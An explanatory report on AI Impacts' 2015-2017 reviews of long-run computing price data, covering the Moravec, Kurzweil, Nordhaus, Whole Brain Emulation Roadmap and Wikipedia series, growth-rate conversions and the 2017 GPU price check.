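# AI Impacts' reviews of long-run computing price data, 2015 to 2017

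## What AI Impacts reviewed and why computing prices mattered

AI Impacts is a small research group that studies when human-level artificial intelligence might arrive and what would follow. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started it in 2014, and it is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, California. Between 2015 and 2017 the group published a series of web pages on the price of computing. Most of the long-run data came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the Yale economist William Nordhaus, and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap* (2008) is a study of what it would take to simulate a brain on a computer. AI Impacts compared the growth rates in records like these and used the result to estimate when a computer as powerful as the brain would cost no more than a person.

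In 2015 AI Impacts concluded that the amount of computing a dollar buys had probably grown tenfold roughly every four years over the previous quarter-century. In late 2017 it checked recent prices and found slower growth, tenfold every ten to sixteen years.

In January 2015, Grace described the project in *The AI Impacts Blog* (2015) as "something like a (brief) encyclopedia of semi-original AI forecasting research". She and Christiano were the project's authors at the time. The encyclopedia entries on hardware have no byline, but the accompanying blog posts carry Grace's name. The group also planned to keep revising its entries, which makes it harder to tell what the group believed in a given year.

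### Why the price of computing seemed informative

Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, wanted a price trend to help judge when human-level AI might arrive. She supposed that the brain is something like a computer and asked what would happen when a large project could afford as much computation as a brain performs. At one extreme, the brain's methods are simple, and whoever first tries brain-like software on enough hardware gets human-level AI more or less at once. At the other, the brain relies on undiscovered algorithms, and making up for not knowing them would take unimaginable amounts of hardware. Grace thought most possibilities lay between the two. In those cases, the date when brain-scale hardware becomes affordable does not determine when human-level AI arrives, but it is a disproportionately likely time for it.

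The date is also informative once it has passed. If brain-scale hardware became cheap and nothing happened, hardware could not be the overwhelming factor, and Grace would expect a longer wait. To find the date, she needed to know the current price of hardware, how fast that price falls, how much computation the brain performs, and how much anyone would pay. The long-run price records are mainly evidence of how fast the price falls.

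In *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), AI Impacts defined hardware as "human-level" when machines can perform as many computations as a human brain at no greater cost than running one. Software is human-level when it uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does. With both, a machine could do what a person does at the same cost. But very good software might compensate for weaker hardware, or very good hardware for weaker software, so human-level AI could come before or after human-level hardware.

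How far hardware and software can substitute for each other was therefore a central question, and AI Impacts had little evidence on it. In *Research topic*, a list of possible projects, the group proposed that an AI researcher attempt a 1980s benchmark problem using modern knowledge but 1980s machines, then compare the result with what researchers achieved at the time. It guessed that this would take about 2,000 hours.

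Luke Muehlhauser reviewed AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded AI Impacts, in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015). He drew on Grace's April post and gave extrapolation from hardware "very little weight". He pointed out that estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude, and that most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. All the adjustments he had seen made to hardware trends to account for the difficulty of software seemed to be based on intuition. These objections do not depend on whether the price records are accurate.

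### The pages, in order

- 10 March 2015: *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) is the main review, in which AI Impacts compared four long-run records and worked out a growth rate from each.
- 4 April 2015: Grace's post on preliminary prices combines the trend with published estimates of the brain's computing power.
- July 2015: *Costs of human-level hardware* has price ranges for hardware that matches the brain in calculation, in moving information internally (traversed edges per second, or TEPS) and in storage.
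- 26 October 2017: *Computing hardware performance data collections* (2017) is a list of sixteen public sources of performance figures, with notes on dead links and on benchmarks that had changed.
- 11 November 2017: *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) is the check on recent prices, based on graphics chips.
- 22 December 2017: the timeline page, where AI Impacts turned prices and growth rates into probabilities for the date of human-level hardware.
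- 16 February 2018: *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* (2018) is a spreadsheet copy of Nordhaus's data, with a warning that his figures appear to differ from other sources by orders of magnitude and that nobody had yet looked into why.

AI Impacts kept revising the first page until June 2022, so its present text includes material from different years. The comparison of the four records dates from 2015. One of the records is a Wikipedia table that the group copied on 2 March of that year, and Grace was already using the four-year rate in her April post. MIRI (2015) listed both pieces among AI Impacts' new articles on 1 May. The statement that progress had been slower "over the past 6-8 years" must be a later addition, because it rests on prices from about 2011 to 2017, so it isn't evidence that AI Impacts saw a slowdown in 2015.

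The group treated a companion page on current prices, *2015 FLOPS prices*, the same way. The 2015 text gives a lowest price of about $3 per GFLOPS (a billion arithmetic operations per second). In a later note at the top, AI Impacts warns that other records imply prices below $1 since 2008 and says it has not resolved the conflict.

### Units and benchmarks

The older records mostly count instructions. MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second, and Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, gives the basic formula:

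MIPS = clock rate / (cycles per instruction × 10⁶)

The clock rate is the number of ticks per second of the processor's internal clock. MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second, so a computer that completes 10 million instructions in 2 seconds runs at 5 MIPS. This measure is limited because instructions vary in how much work they involve. A division takes more work than an addition, and a processor with a small set of simple instructions needs more of them to finish the same job.

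Engineers dealt with this by timing machines on a standard program, called a benchmark. For MIPS the usual benchmark was Dhrystone, a short artificial program from 1984. Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX 11-780 counts as exactly 1 MIPS by convention, and until the mid-1990s engineers rated other machines by dividing their Dhrystone score by the VAX's. A figure of 50 MIPS therefore often means that a machine scored fifty times as high as the VAX, not that it ran 50 million instructions per second. AI Impacts reports Nordhaus's data in millions of standard operations per second (MSOPS), where a standard operation is a weighted mix of additions and multiplications. Nordhaus treats one MSOPS as about one MIPS.

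FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, measure how fast a computer does arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. The best-known benchmark is LINPACK, which has the computer solve a large set of linear equations. A single chip's figure depends on the precision of the numbers. Double precision uses twice as many bits as single precision, and AI Impacts found graphics chips that were up to thirty-two times slower at it. Many published figures give theoretical peak performance, which manufacturers calculate from a chip's specifications rather than measure, and which is higher than the speed in use.

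Prices are given either in dollars per FLOPS or in FLOPS per dollar. At $3 per GFLOPS, a dollar buys about 330 million FLOPS. AI Impacts also spreads the purchase price over a machine's life to compare it with a wage. Three years contain about 26,300 hours, so $3 per GFLOPS comes to roughly $1.1 × 10⁻¹³ per FLOPS-hour, which is one FLOPS of capacity for one hour. Multiplying this by the trillions of FLOPS or more attributed to the brain gives an hourly price for that much computing.

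Prices from different decades also have to be converted to the same year's dollars. Nordhaus's 2001 draft uses 1998 dollars. His 2007 article, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, uses 2006 dollars, adjusted with the price index for the whole economy. The choice of base year only shifts a series up or down. Skipping the adjustment would matter more, but the error would still be small compared with the total gain. With inflation at 3% a year, general prices rise about ninefold in 75 years, so unadjusted prices would understate the gain in computing by nearly one order of magnitude (a factor of ten), while the real gain since the 1940s is around fourteen orders of magnitude.

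### Why a long trend survives bad data

In a hypothetical 75-year record, computing per dollar grows by fifteen orders of magnitude, or an average of one every five years. If the final price is wrong by a factor of ten, correcting it changes the total to fourteen or sixteen orders of magnitude and the average to one every 5.4 or 4.7 years, which would change few forecasts much.

A tenfold error in the data makes a trend estimate based on only five years unusable. If computing per dollar grows tenfold every four years, it should grow by 1.25 orders of magnitude in five. With a tenfold error, the measured growth would be 0.25 or 2.25 orders of magnitude, which implies a tenfold gain every 20 years or every 2.2 years. Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, similarly noted that points accurate only to within three orders of magnitude are fine for a trend that covers ten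 or fifteen, but that half an order of magnitude of recent progress "could be entirely lost in that much noise".

An error that changes every figure by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate, however large it is. AI Impacts could therefore still use Nordhaus's growth rate, even though the scale on one of his charts seemed to be off by about seven orders of magnitude. Similarly, it assumed that theoretical peak figures exceed real speeds by a roughly constant factor. Errors that change over time do distort the growth rate, and changes to a benchmark can cause them. AI Impacts noted that two versions of Geekbench, a popular testing program, gave scores that differed by a factor of about five for the same hardware. That difference equals more than eight years of progress at the slower pace the group found in 2017.

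For the 2017 check, AI Impacts wanted large sets of consistent figures. It used theoretical peak speeds of graphics chips from Wikipedia and scores from Passmark, which runs its own benchmark and also lists prices. When calculations gave unbelievable results, the group looked for the errors behind them. AI Impacts warned that any remaining mistakes would probably be ones that made the results look believable. Because the four-year trend was the natural expectation, this bias was more likely to hide a slowdown than to create a false one.

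If every price is off by the same factor, that doesn't change the growth rate, but it does change the starting price and therefore the forecast date. A tenfold error moves the date by four years at the faster pace and by about twelve at the slower one.

### Converting growth rates

Authors report the same kind of trend as yearly growth, as a doubling time or as the years needed for a tenfold gain. AI Impacts mostly uses the last. If computing per dollar grows by a fraction g each year, then after t years a dollar buys (1 + g)ᵗ times as much. Setting that equal to 10 and solving for t gives

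years per tenfold gain = ln 10 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 10 is about 2.303. For growth of 55% a year, ln 1.55 is 0.438, and 2.303 / 0.438 is about 5.3 years. A doubling time needs only multiplication, since a tenfold gain is 3.32 doublings. The growth factors in the December 2017 timeline, 1.16 and 1.78 a year, come out at 15.5 and 4.0 years, which are the slow recent trend and the faster long-run one.

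Economists often use a logarithmic rate instead, which is ln(1 + g). The two rates are nearly equal when growth is slow, so 3% ordinary growth is 2.96% logarithmic. They differ widely at the speed of computing, and growth of 100% a year, a yearly doubling, is a logarithmic rate of 69.3%. The number of years per tenfold gain is 2.303 divided by the logarithmic rate.

| Published rate | Ordinary yearly growth | Logarithmic rate | Years per tenfold gain |
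|---|---|---|---|
| 55% a year (Nordhaus's average since 1940) | 55% | 43.8% | 5.3 |
| About 80% a year (Nordhaus since 1980, as AI Impacts reports it) | 80% | 58.8% | 3.9 |
| Doubling every 3.7 years (Passmark scores per dollar) | 21% | 18.7% | 12.3 |
| 64% a year, logarithmic (Nordhaus's 2007 article, after 1980) | 90% | 64% | 3.6 |

Nordhaus's own papers show how easily ordinary and logarithmic growth rates can be confused. In the July 2001 draft, Nordhaus put growth since 1980 at 58% a year and equated it with a factor of 100 per decade. That fits ordinary growth, which gives a factor of 97 in ten years, while logarithmic growth would give about 330. In the 2007 article, Nordhaus states that all his growth rates are logarithmic. Treating his 64% as an ordinary rate would give 4.7 years per tenfold gain instead of the correct 3.6. A logarithmic 58% equals 79% in ordinary terms, very close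 to the 80% that AI Impacts took from a later 2001 version of the paper, so the difference between the two versions may come from a change of convention and not from new data.

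## The long historical series of Moravec, Kurzweil and Nordhaus

Mechanical adding machines can't run benchmarks like Dhrystone or LINPACK, so a price record that goes back to 1900 needs another way to compare them with modern processors. Hans Moravec devised a formula for this in the 1980s. Ray Kurzweil drew on Moravec's data for his own chart, and William Nordhaus started from both men's data before going back to the original sources.

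### Moravec's formula and charts

Moravec published the formula in *Mind Children* (1988), a book about the future of robots. He defined computing power as the amount of information a machine delivers per second. "Information" has a technical meaning here, which comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon: an outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a surprising outcome carries more than a predictable one. In the version that Nordhaus printed in 2007, the formula is

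computing power = (6 + log₂ memory + word length / 2) / ((7 × add time + multiply time) / 8)

The first bracket estimates how many bits a typical operation delivers. Word length is the number of binary digits the machine handles at once. Memory enters only through its logarithm, so doubling it adds one bit. The second bracket is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication.

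Whirlwind, an early MIT computer with 16-bit words, can serve as a worked example. Nordhaus's July 2001 draft lists it with about 4,096 bytes of memory, 50,000 additions a second and 33,300 multiplications a second. An addition therefore took 20 microseconds and a multiplication 30, for a weighted average of 21.25. The first bracket comes to 6 + 12 + 8 = 26 bits, so Whirlwind delivered about 1.22 million bits a second. Nordhaus counts 20 million bits a second as one MIPS, which gives 0.061 MIPS, matching his table. His 2001 and 2002 drafts print the formula with the full word length, which would give 0.080 MIPS, so they probably misprinted a formula he had applied correctly.

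The formula needs only a few facts about a machine. These are available for nearly every computer since 1940, and researchers can estimate them for older calculators and even for a clerk with a pencil. But the formula covers only basic arithmetic and leaves out most of what later computers do, as well as any gains from better software.

Moravec began charting costs in 1974. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalls that his first chart showed the price of a transistor falling a hundredfold every decade, from $100 in 1950 to one cent in 1970. In *Mind Children* he compared the computing power of whole machines with their cost. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec 1998) updated the chart to show how many MIPS $1,000 would buy, using 150 computers from 1900 to 1997. Steady exponential growth would look like a straight line on the chart's logarithmic vertical axis,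 but Moravec's points curve upward, so he concluded that growth was faster than exponential.

Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), a preview of a chapter from his book *Robot*, gave the doubling times behind this conclusion. Computing power doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by 1997. These rates correspond to a tenfold gain every 6.6, 5.0 and 3.3 years, respectively.

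### Kurzweil's chart and the claim of accelerating growth

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil made the same claim about a similar chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, which plots calculations per second per $1,000 since 1900. The book's online source list for the chart includes both *Mind Children* and Moravec's 1997 data file, along with computer histories, museum websites and trade magazines. A companion chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, uses the same sources. The "fifth paradigm" is the integrated circuit, which followed electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. Since Kurzweil's data overlap with Moravec's, the upward curve in his chart is only partly independent evidence for acceleration.

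Kurzweil claims that the growth rate itself rises, so each doubling tends to take less time than the one before, whereas in ordinary exponential growth the doubling time stays the same. AI Impacts did not include his chart among the four long-run records it compared in 2015, and its hardware pages use Kurzweil only for an estimate of the brain's computing power.

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds one point to Kurzweil's chart, an AMD graphics card with a speed of 21.4 trillion FLOPS and a price of $269.99. The post fits an accelerating curve to the whole century and gets a current doubling time of about 0.93 years, while recent studies had found two to three years. It argues that the results differ because each hardware technology starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens out, so a study of graphics chips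 alone would miss the jump to whatever replaces them. It roughly estimates that computing would become ten times cheaper by 2030 on an ordinary exponential trend and a thousand times cheaper on the accelerating one.

Several readers objected. One saw no theoretical reason for such a curve and pointed to physical limits on the size and energy use of transistors. The author replied that prices can fall even if chips stop getting faster, because manufacturing can become cheaper. Another reader asked how well the model would have predicted the past. The author acknowledged fitting the curve by eye to Kurzweil's own curve. The thousandfold figure is steep even compared with that fit, since it would require a doubling every 0.7 years on average.

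The most useful objection came from a former chip designer, who looked at Wikipedia's list of cheap hardware. A hundredfold gain took six years from 1997, the next took nine, and the one after that took eleven and ended with the same AMD card. Progress therefore slowed, with each tenfold gain taking 3 years, then 4.5, then 5.5. The list is a weak source, but it covers the years in dispute, whereas a single new point close to an old curve can't show whether growth was speeding up or slowing down just before it.

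### How Nordhaus joined the measures together

Nordhaus kept revising and expanding his 2001 working paper until it became the 2007 article. The July 2001 draft covers 107 devices, the March 2002 draft covers 187, and the article covers 253.

In the article, Nordhaus used whichever measure suited the machines of each period and joined the results into one index. The index equals 1 for a person who, calculating by hand, can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds.

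Until the Second World War, almost all commercial machines could only add, so Nordhaus began with addition times. If a machine couldn't multiply, he assumed that its operator would do so by repeated addition. He then used Moravec's formula to put these early devices on the same scale as later computers.

For machines from the war until about 1975, Nordhaus relied mainly on an index by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation. Knight's index also uses memory and word length, but it includes the time a computer spends on input and output. Knight based his mix of operations on what computers actually did, drawing on 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs on IBM machines, according to Nordhaus's 2002 draft. Nordhaus could not find any of Knight's underlying data.

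For newer machines, Nordhaus used benchmarks. He used Dhrystone for 1984 to 1990 and, from 1993, a suite called SPEC, which includes chess, word processing and physics simulations. He treated scores on different benchmarks as roughly constant multiples of one another. The VAX 11-780, which counts as 1 MIPS, scores about 150 million on his index.

Moravec and Kurzweil had not explained their figures for the earliest machines, and Nordhaus wrote in July 2001 that asking them had produced nothing useful. By then, he and a colleague had found at least partial performance data for 10 of the 18 earliest systems. By March 2002, Nordhaus had concluded that some of Moravec's data was inaccurate and was checking all of it against original sources. He did not say how large the errors were. For the article, he collected data on 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered the data for 12 of them reasonably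 reliable.

The early ratings are rough, as the abacus shows. One source for its rating was a 1946 contest in Tokyo, where a Japanese champion took an average of 75 seconds to add 50 numbers on an abacus and the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator took 120. This would make an abacus about 4.5 times as fast as calculating by hand, but the requirements for the lowest Japanese abacus licence suggested an advantage of only about 10%.

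Because the index joins so many measures, small errors at each link could have added up. To test for this, Nordhaus had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions, which took 60 and 315 seconds respectively. He put these times directly into Moravec's formula, skipping the intermediate links. By this method, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand, compared with 410 billion on the chained index. The 15% gap is small next to a gain of more than eleven orders of magnitude. However, the test covers only simple arithmetic on one modern machine, so errors in the middle of the series could have cancelled out.

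The choice of benchmark made more difference. For 1992 to 2002, Nordhaus compared his index with WorldBench, a test based on ordinary office programs. Performance per dollar grew at a logarithmic rate of 52% a year on WorldBench (a tenfold gain every 4.4 years) and 62% a year on his index (every 3.7 years). AI Impacts' four-year estimate falls between the two.

Nordhaus also priced complete computers, including parts that do no computing. In late 2005, for example, a Dell desktop cost $809, including $218 for the processor. He estimated that leaving out the other parts would have changed the annual fall in price over the previous four decades only from 45% to 48%.

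### How fast prices fell in each period

Nordhaus estimates that the inflation-adjusted price of a calculation fell about 7.1 trillionfold between manual calculation in 1850 and the computers of 2006. The article's conclusion instead gives a gain of about 2 trillion, which matches the increase in speed in his summary table, so he may have used the wrong number. Relative to wages, the price fell 73 trillionfold.

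Almost all of the fall in price came after the Second World War. Nordhaus used a statistical test to find the most likely turning point, which was 1944, although he could not rule out neighbouring years. He then fitted a trend whose slope could change every ten years. He gives the results as logarithmic rates, and the other two columns of the table convert them.

| Period | Logarithmic rate per year | Ordinary yearly growth in computing per dollar | Years per tenfold gain |
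|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 0.6% | about 380 |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 57% | 5.1 |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 53% | 5.4 |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 44% | 6.3 |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 24% | 10.7 |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 110% | 3.1 |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 84% | 3.8 |

These rates do not fit a smooth acceleration. Growth jumped after 1945, slowed for four decades, jumped again after 1985 and then slowed slightly, though only the two jumps are statistically clear. A rising curve drawn through the whole century can look convincing because growth was close to zero before 1945 and faster after 1985 than before, but extending that curve assumes another jump.

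Moravec estimated that by 1940 calculators were a thousand times as fast as calculation by hand. Nordhaus, who had checked the early machines more carefully, found that the best of them were only ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. The post-war boom looks more like the continuation of an older trend with Moravec's figure, and closer to a sudden break after a flat line with Nordhaus's.

The timing of the slow period is less certain than the table suggests. Nordhaus places it in the 1970s, although the slowest row runs from 1975 to 1985. His July 2001 draft found the slowest growth in the 1960s, at a logarithmic 19% a year, and in 2002 he described relative stagnation from 1960 to 1980. By 2007, more machines and better data had shifted his estimate of the slow period by more than a decade, and he treated its timing and cause as an open question.

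The long-run average barely changed between versions of Nordhaus's paper. The September 2001 version, which AI Impacts cited, puts it at 55% a year since 1940. In the 2002 draft it is close to 50%, and in the article it is a logarithmic 45% since 1945, or 57% in ordinary terms. All three imply a tenfold gain every five to six years.

AI Impacts' other figure from Nordhaus, growth of about 80% a year since 1980, also holds up. The July draft's 58% is probably the same rate in logarithmic form. The draft's regression table has logarithmic rates of 58.6% for the 1980s and 58.1% for the 1990s, before adjusting for inflation, both equivalent to annual growth of about 80%.

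### The seven orders of magnitude

AI Impacts compared the scale of Nordhaus's main chart with sources such as Moravec and judged the vertical axis to be mislabelled by seven orders of magnitude. It did not say whether the labels were too high or too low.

Nordhaus's figures are too low to be purchase prices. The July 2001 draft lists the average computer of 2001 at $1,730 and 3,100 MIPS, or about $0.56 per MIPS. The cost in the same row of the table is $0.000000043, about 13 million times less. At that price per MIPS, the whole computer would have cost about a hundredth of a cent.

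The likely explanation is that the chart shows the cost of using a computer, as if it were rented. Nordhaus calculated a user cost of capital, which is the yearly cost of owning a machine, including interest and depreciation. The 2002 draft assumes 10% interest, 20% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year, so a $1,000 computer costs $300 a year. If it runs at 1,000 MIPS, it performs 7.2 billion batches of a million instructions a year, and each batch costs about $0.00000004. The same computer costs $1 per MIPS to buy. Both numbers are correct, but they differ because $1 is the price of a speed rather than of a quantity of work.

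The July 2001 draft fits this explanation well. It uses a depreciation rate of 30%, so the average computer of 2001 should cost about $0.000000031 per million instructions before running costs. Nordhaus also included running costs, which could account for the rest of his $0.000000043. The column in his table is headed "Total cost per million calculations", but the chart's axis is labelled "Cost per MIPS-E" (MIPS-equivalent). The chart's numbers seem to be correct, but the axis seems to be mislabelled.

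Moravec's and Nordhaus's figures differ by seven orders of magnitude, but only in the cost per million calculations. A disagreement about the machines could not explain this gap, because their purchase prices per MIPS differ by a factor of only about two. Moravec put the price of 1 MIPS in a low-end personal computer at $1,000 in 1990. The average 1990 machine in Nordhaus's table cost $5,690 and ran at 12.5 MIPS, or about $455 per MIPS.

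This remains an inference, because Nordhaus did not explain the label and AI Impacts used the September version, not the July one. But the caption that AI Impacts quoted from the September version also describes a cost per million operations per second. The July draft contains a similar slip where it defines one MIPS-equivalent as the ability to add 20 million numbers a second, since Whirlwind's rating implies fewer than a million. Nordhaus seems to have confused additions with the 20 million information units in his conversion from Moravec's formula.

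If the explanation is right, Nordhaus's growth rates are unaffected, but his price levels need converting before they can be compared with other sources. Under the July 2001 assumptions, an hour of use costs 1/5,000 of the purchase price, compared with about 1/26,300 under AI Impacts' three-year method. Even with the units corrected, the same computer would therefore look about five times as expensive under Nordhaus's method.

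## The Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap figures and the combined trend

AI Impacts compared Nordhaus's growth rates with those in three other records. One is Appendix B of the *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap*, by Sandberg and Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. They fitted trends to McCallum's table of processors to forecast how much computing a future project could buy. The table, *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*, lists machines with their clock speeds, memory, MIPS ratings, and scores on LINPACK and several versions of SPEC.

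### The roadmap's fits

Sandberg and Bostrom converted prices to 2007 dollars and fitted one exponential curve to the whole period. MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years. Machine speed alone grew tenfold every 7.1 years, so roughly four-fifths of the gain in MIPS per dollar came from faster machines and the rest from cheaper ones.

They tested the fit with a bootstrap, drawing many random samples from the list of machines and refitting the curve to each. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 5.9 years. It accounts for chance in which machines are in the table, but assumes a single growth rate throughout.

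That assumption is doubtful, because when Sandberg and Bostrom fitted 20-year stretches separately, the results clustered around 4.4, 8.7 and 3.5 years per tenfold gain. The 3.5-year rate is the most recent. Growth was slowest in the 1970s and 1980s, perhaps because manufacturers were selling cheap home computers with weak processors. For forecasting, they used a range of 3.5 to 8.7 years, with 5.6 as the middle estimate. They later call this a 95% range, though it is only the spread of the shorter fits. Over 30 years, the bootstrap interval implies a gain of 5.1 to 5.7 orders of magnitude, while the wider range implies 3.4 to 8.6.

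FLOPS per dollar, measured with LINPACK, grew tenfold every 7.7 years, with a bootstrap interval of 6.5 to 9.2 years. These data are noisier than the MIPS data, and the growth rate is less certain. To check it, Sandberg and Bostrom compared machines that had both ratings and found that FLOPS grew as MIPS to the power of 0.89, so a tenfold gain in MIPS went with a gain of about 7.8-fold in FLOPS. Since MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, FLOPS per dollar would grow tenfold about every 6.3 years, slightly below the interval from the direct fit.

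### The other two series

Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber compiled another MIPS series for MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014). They wanted to correct the impression that everything in computing improves exponentially. Clock speeds had stalled in 2004 and memory per dollar was growing more slowly than before, but computing per dollar still seemed to be on trend. To show this, they added data on newer processors from four hardware websites to a dataset that Koh and Magee had published in 2006. They did not use Kurzweil's chart because they could not find his sources or tell whether he had adjusted for inflation.

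AI Impacts found that price performance in this series grew by 14.2 orders of magnitude in the 74 years from 1940, or one every 5.2 years. From 2000 to 2014 it grew by 3.5 orders of magnitude, or one every four years. But price performance in the data drops sharply in the last few years, so the recent rate depends on the end year chosen.

The growth rate also changed over the period the long-run average covers. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested Koh and Magee's data, using only machines that set a record when they appeared. They rejected a constant growth rate. A smoothly accelerating curve and a pair of exponentials with a single break between them both fitted better, but they could not tell from the data which was right.

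The last series is a short table on Wikipedia with the price of one GFLOPS in different years. It shows a fall of 14 orders of magnitude in 54 years, or one every 3.9 years. From 1997 to 2015 the price fell by 5.7 orders of magnitude, or one every 3.2 years. AI Impacts called the table "dubious". Many entries had no citation, and AI Impacts could not confirm the 2015 price in half an hour of searching. That price was less than a tenth of any it had found itself. If the 2015 price was ten times too low, correcting it would raise the recent figure only from 3.2 to 3.8 years.

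### How AI Impacts combined the four

AI Impacts compared the growth rates and chose round numbers that fitted most of them, without merging the data or calculating a weighted average.

| Series | Measure | Years per tenfold gain, long run | Years per tenfold gain, recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | MSOPS | 5.3 (since 1940) | 3.9 (1980–2001) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | 5.6 | 3.5 (latest 20-year fits) |
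| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOPS | 7.7 | no estimate |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | 5.2 (since 1940) | 4.0 (2000–2014) |
| Wikipedia | GFLOPS | 3.9 (54 years) | 3.2 (1997–2015) |

For MIPS since the 1940s, the three estimates are close together, and AI Impacts chose a tenfold gain roughly every five years. For FLOPS, it chose 7.7 years over 3.9 because Wikipedia had only two entries from before 1990 and the roadmap had hundreds. It describes this rate as holding since the 1940s, but LINPACK dates from the 1970s, so the FLOPS data are probably thin for the early decades. For the last quarter-century, AI Impacts put both measures at a tenfold gain about every four years.

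### Which series share their data

Koh and Magee, like Nordhaus, built on Moravec's data, so AI Impacts treated the two series as related. The roadmap and the Wikipedia table seemed more independent, though AI Impacts suspected that they also drew on similar sources.

The suspicion was correct for the roadmap. Nordhaus wrote in March 2002 that his data on the newest computers came from McCallum's website, and his 2007 article also uses McCallum. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that Nordhaus's data gave a tenfold gain every 5.6 years after 1940, exactly their own figure, and took this as agreement, but the two datasets share some machines. AI Impacts cited a September 2001 version of Nordhaus's paper, six months older than the one that credits McCallum, so an overlap with that version is likely but not certain.

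The long-run MIPS rate is therefore based on two datasets, Moravec's and McCallum's, and Nordhaus used both. This is weaker evidence than three separate studies would provide, though a trend this long can hold even if some entries are wrong. AI Impacts suggested checking Moravec's data and merging all the datasets as further work. By October 2017, AI Impacts had found that the links to McCallum's table and to Muehlhauser and Rieber's data were broken, which made this work harder.

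The four-year rate is less well supported. AI Impacts says all the estimates for growth after the 1990s fall between 3.5 and 4 years, but Nordhaus's figure covers 1980 to 2001, and Wikipedia's is 3.2 years unless one uses the full 54 years. Only Wikipedia and Muehlhauser and Rieber have data from after 2002, a period that makes up half of the quarter-century in question.

For FLOPS, the only direct evidence for a four-year rate is the table that AI Impacts rejected for the long run but relied on for recent decades, where the roadmap had no estimate. The roadmap's recent rate for MIPS provides some indirect support, since 3.5 years for MIPS becomes 3.9 years for FLOPS if FLOPS grow as MIPS to the power of 0.89. AI Impacts mentions this relationship in a footnote, but it comes from older machines and is weak evidence about the graphics chips that later became the cheapest source of FLOPS.

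### The 2017 check

AI Impacts (2017) tested whether the four-year rate still held. It looked only at graphics chips (GPUs) and similar processors, because these had become much cheaper per FLOPS than ordinary processors (CPUs), supercomputers or rented cloud computing.

The first dataset combined theoretical peak speeds from Wikipedia with what seemed to be launch prices. It covered Nvidia and AMD GPUs and Intel's Xeon Phi processors, but left out the many chips with no listed price. AI Impacts read the growth rate off a chart of single-precision FLOPS per dollar. The best chips had improved by between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full order of magnitude in ten, or tenfold every 10 to 16 years.

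For the second dataset, AI Impacts collected archived copies of Passmark's list of the GPUs with the best scores for their price. The cheapest entries appeared and disappeared in a way that suggested errors, so it tracked the 95th percentile of the top 50 instead. Passmark scores per dollar doubled every 3.7 years, which is a tenfold increase in about 12 years. These scores were measured and use prices at the time, whereas the Wikipedia figures are calculated speeds at launch prices. An error in one dataset is unlikely to be repeated in the other, so their agreement is some evidence that both are right.

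AI Impacts warned that some errors probably remained. It also suspected that Passmark had changed its CPU benchmark at one point, because high scores suddenly disappeared. The older trends used different measures, which Grace thought could explain the difference in pace but probably didn't.

Neither dataset shows growth slowing between 2011 and 2017, which counts against her view. If growth fell from a four-year to a twelve-year rate, it must have done so before the data begin. Otherwise, the gap comes from a change in what AI Impacts was measuring.

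Grace was also puzzled that the new prices were often far lower than past trends predicted. The roadmap's formula, for example, gives a price of about $430 per GFLOPS in 2007 and, if the trend held, about $11.50 in 2017. The lowest launch price that AI Impacts found in 2017 was $0.03, nearly 400 times lower. Most of the difference probably comes from switching from CPUs to GPUs and from measured LINPACK speeds to theoretical peaks. The switch to GPUs was itself a large gain, which doesn't appear in a study of CPUs alone or GPUs alone.

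If prices fell to $0.03 at the pace AI Impacts found, the cheapest GPUs of 2015 would have cost about $0.04 to $0.05 per GFLOPS at their theoretical peak. The disputed Wikipedia figure, which the group couldn't confirm in 2015, may therefore have been more accurate than AI Impacts' own estimate of $3.

### Later measurements

AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), written mainly by Asya Bergal, repeated the check with more than 38,000 prices for 352 GPUs. It found an even slower rate for single precision, tenfold in about 17 years. Demand from cryptocurrency miners had raised prices in 2017, but the rate before then was almost the same.

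She also measured half precision, which uses 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones and is accurate enough for much AI work. A tenfold gain took about 10 years for half precision, but only about five for fused multiply-adds, which multiply two numbers and add a third in one step. Nvidia had begun adding circuits, called Tensor Cores, that do only these operations. Bergal thought half precision might only be catching up, as designers gave it more of the chip. In 2017, AI Impacts had similarly dismissed a lack of progress in double precision because manufacturers were sacrificing it for single precision. By 2020, single precision was competing for chip space in the same way.

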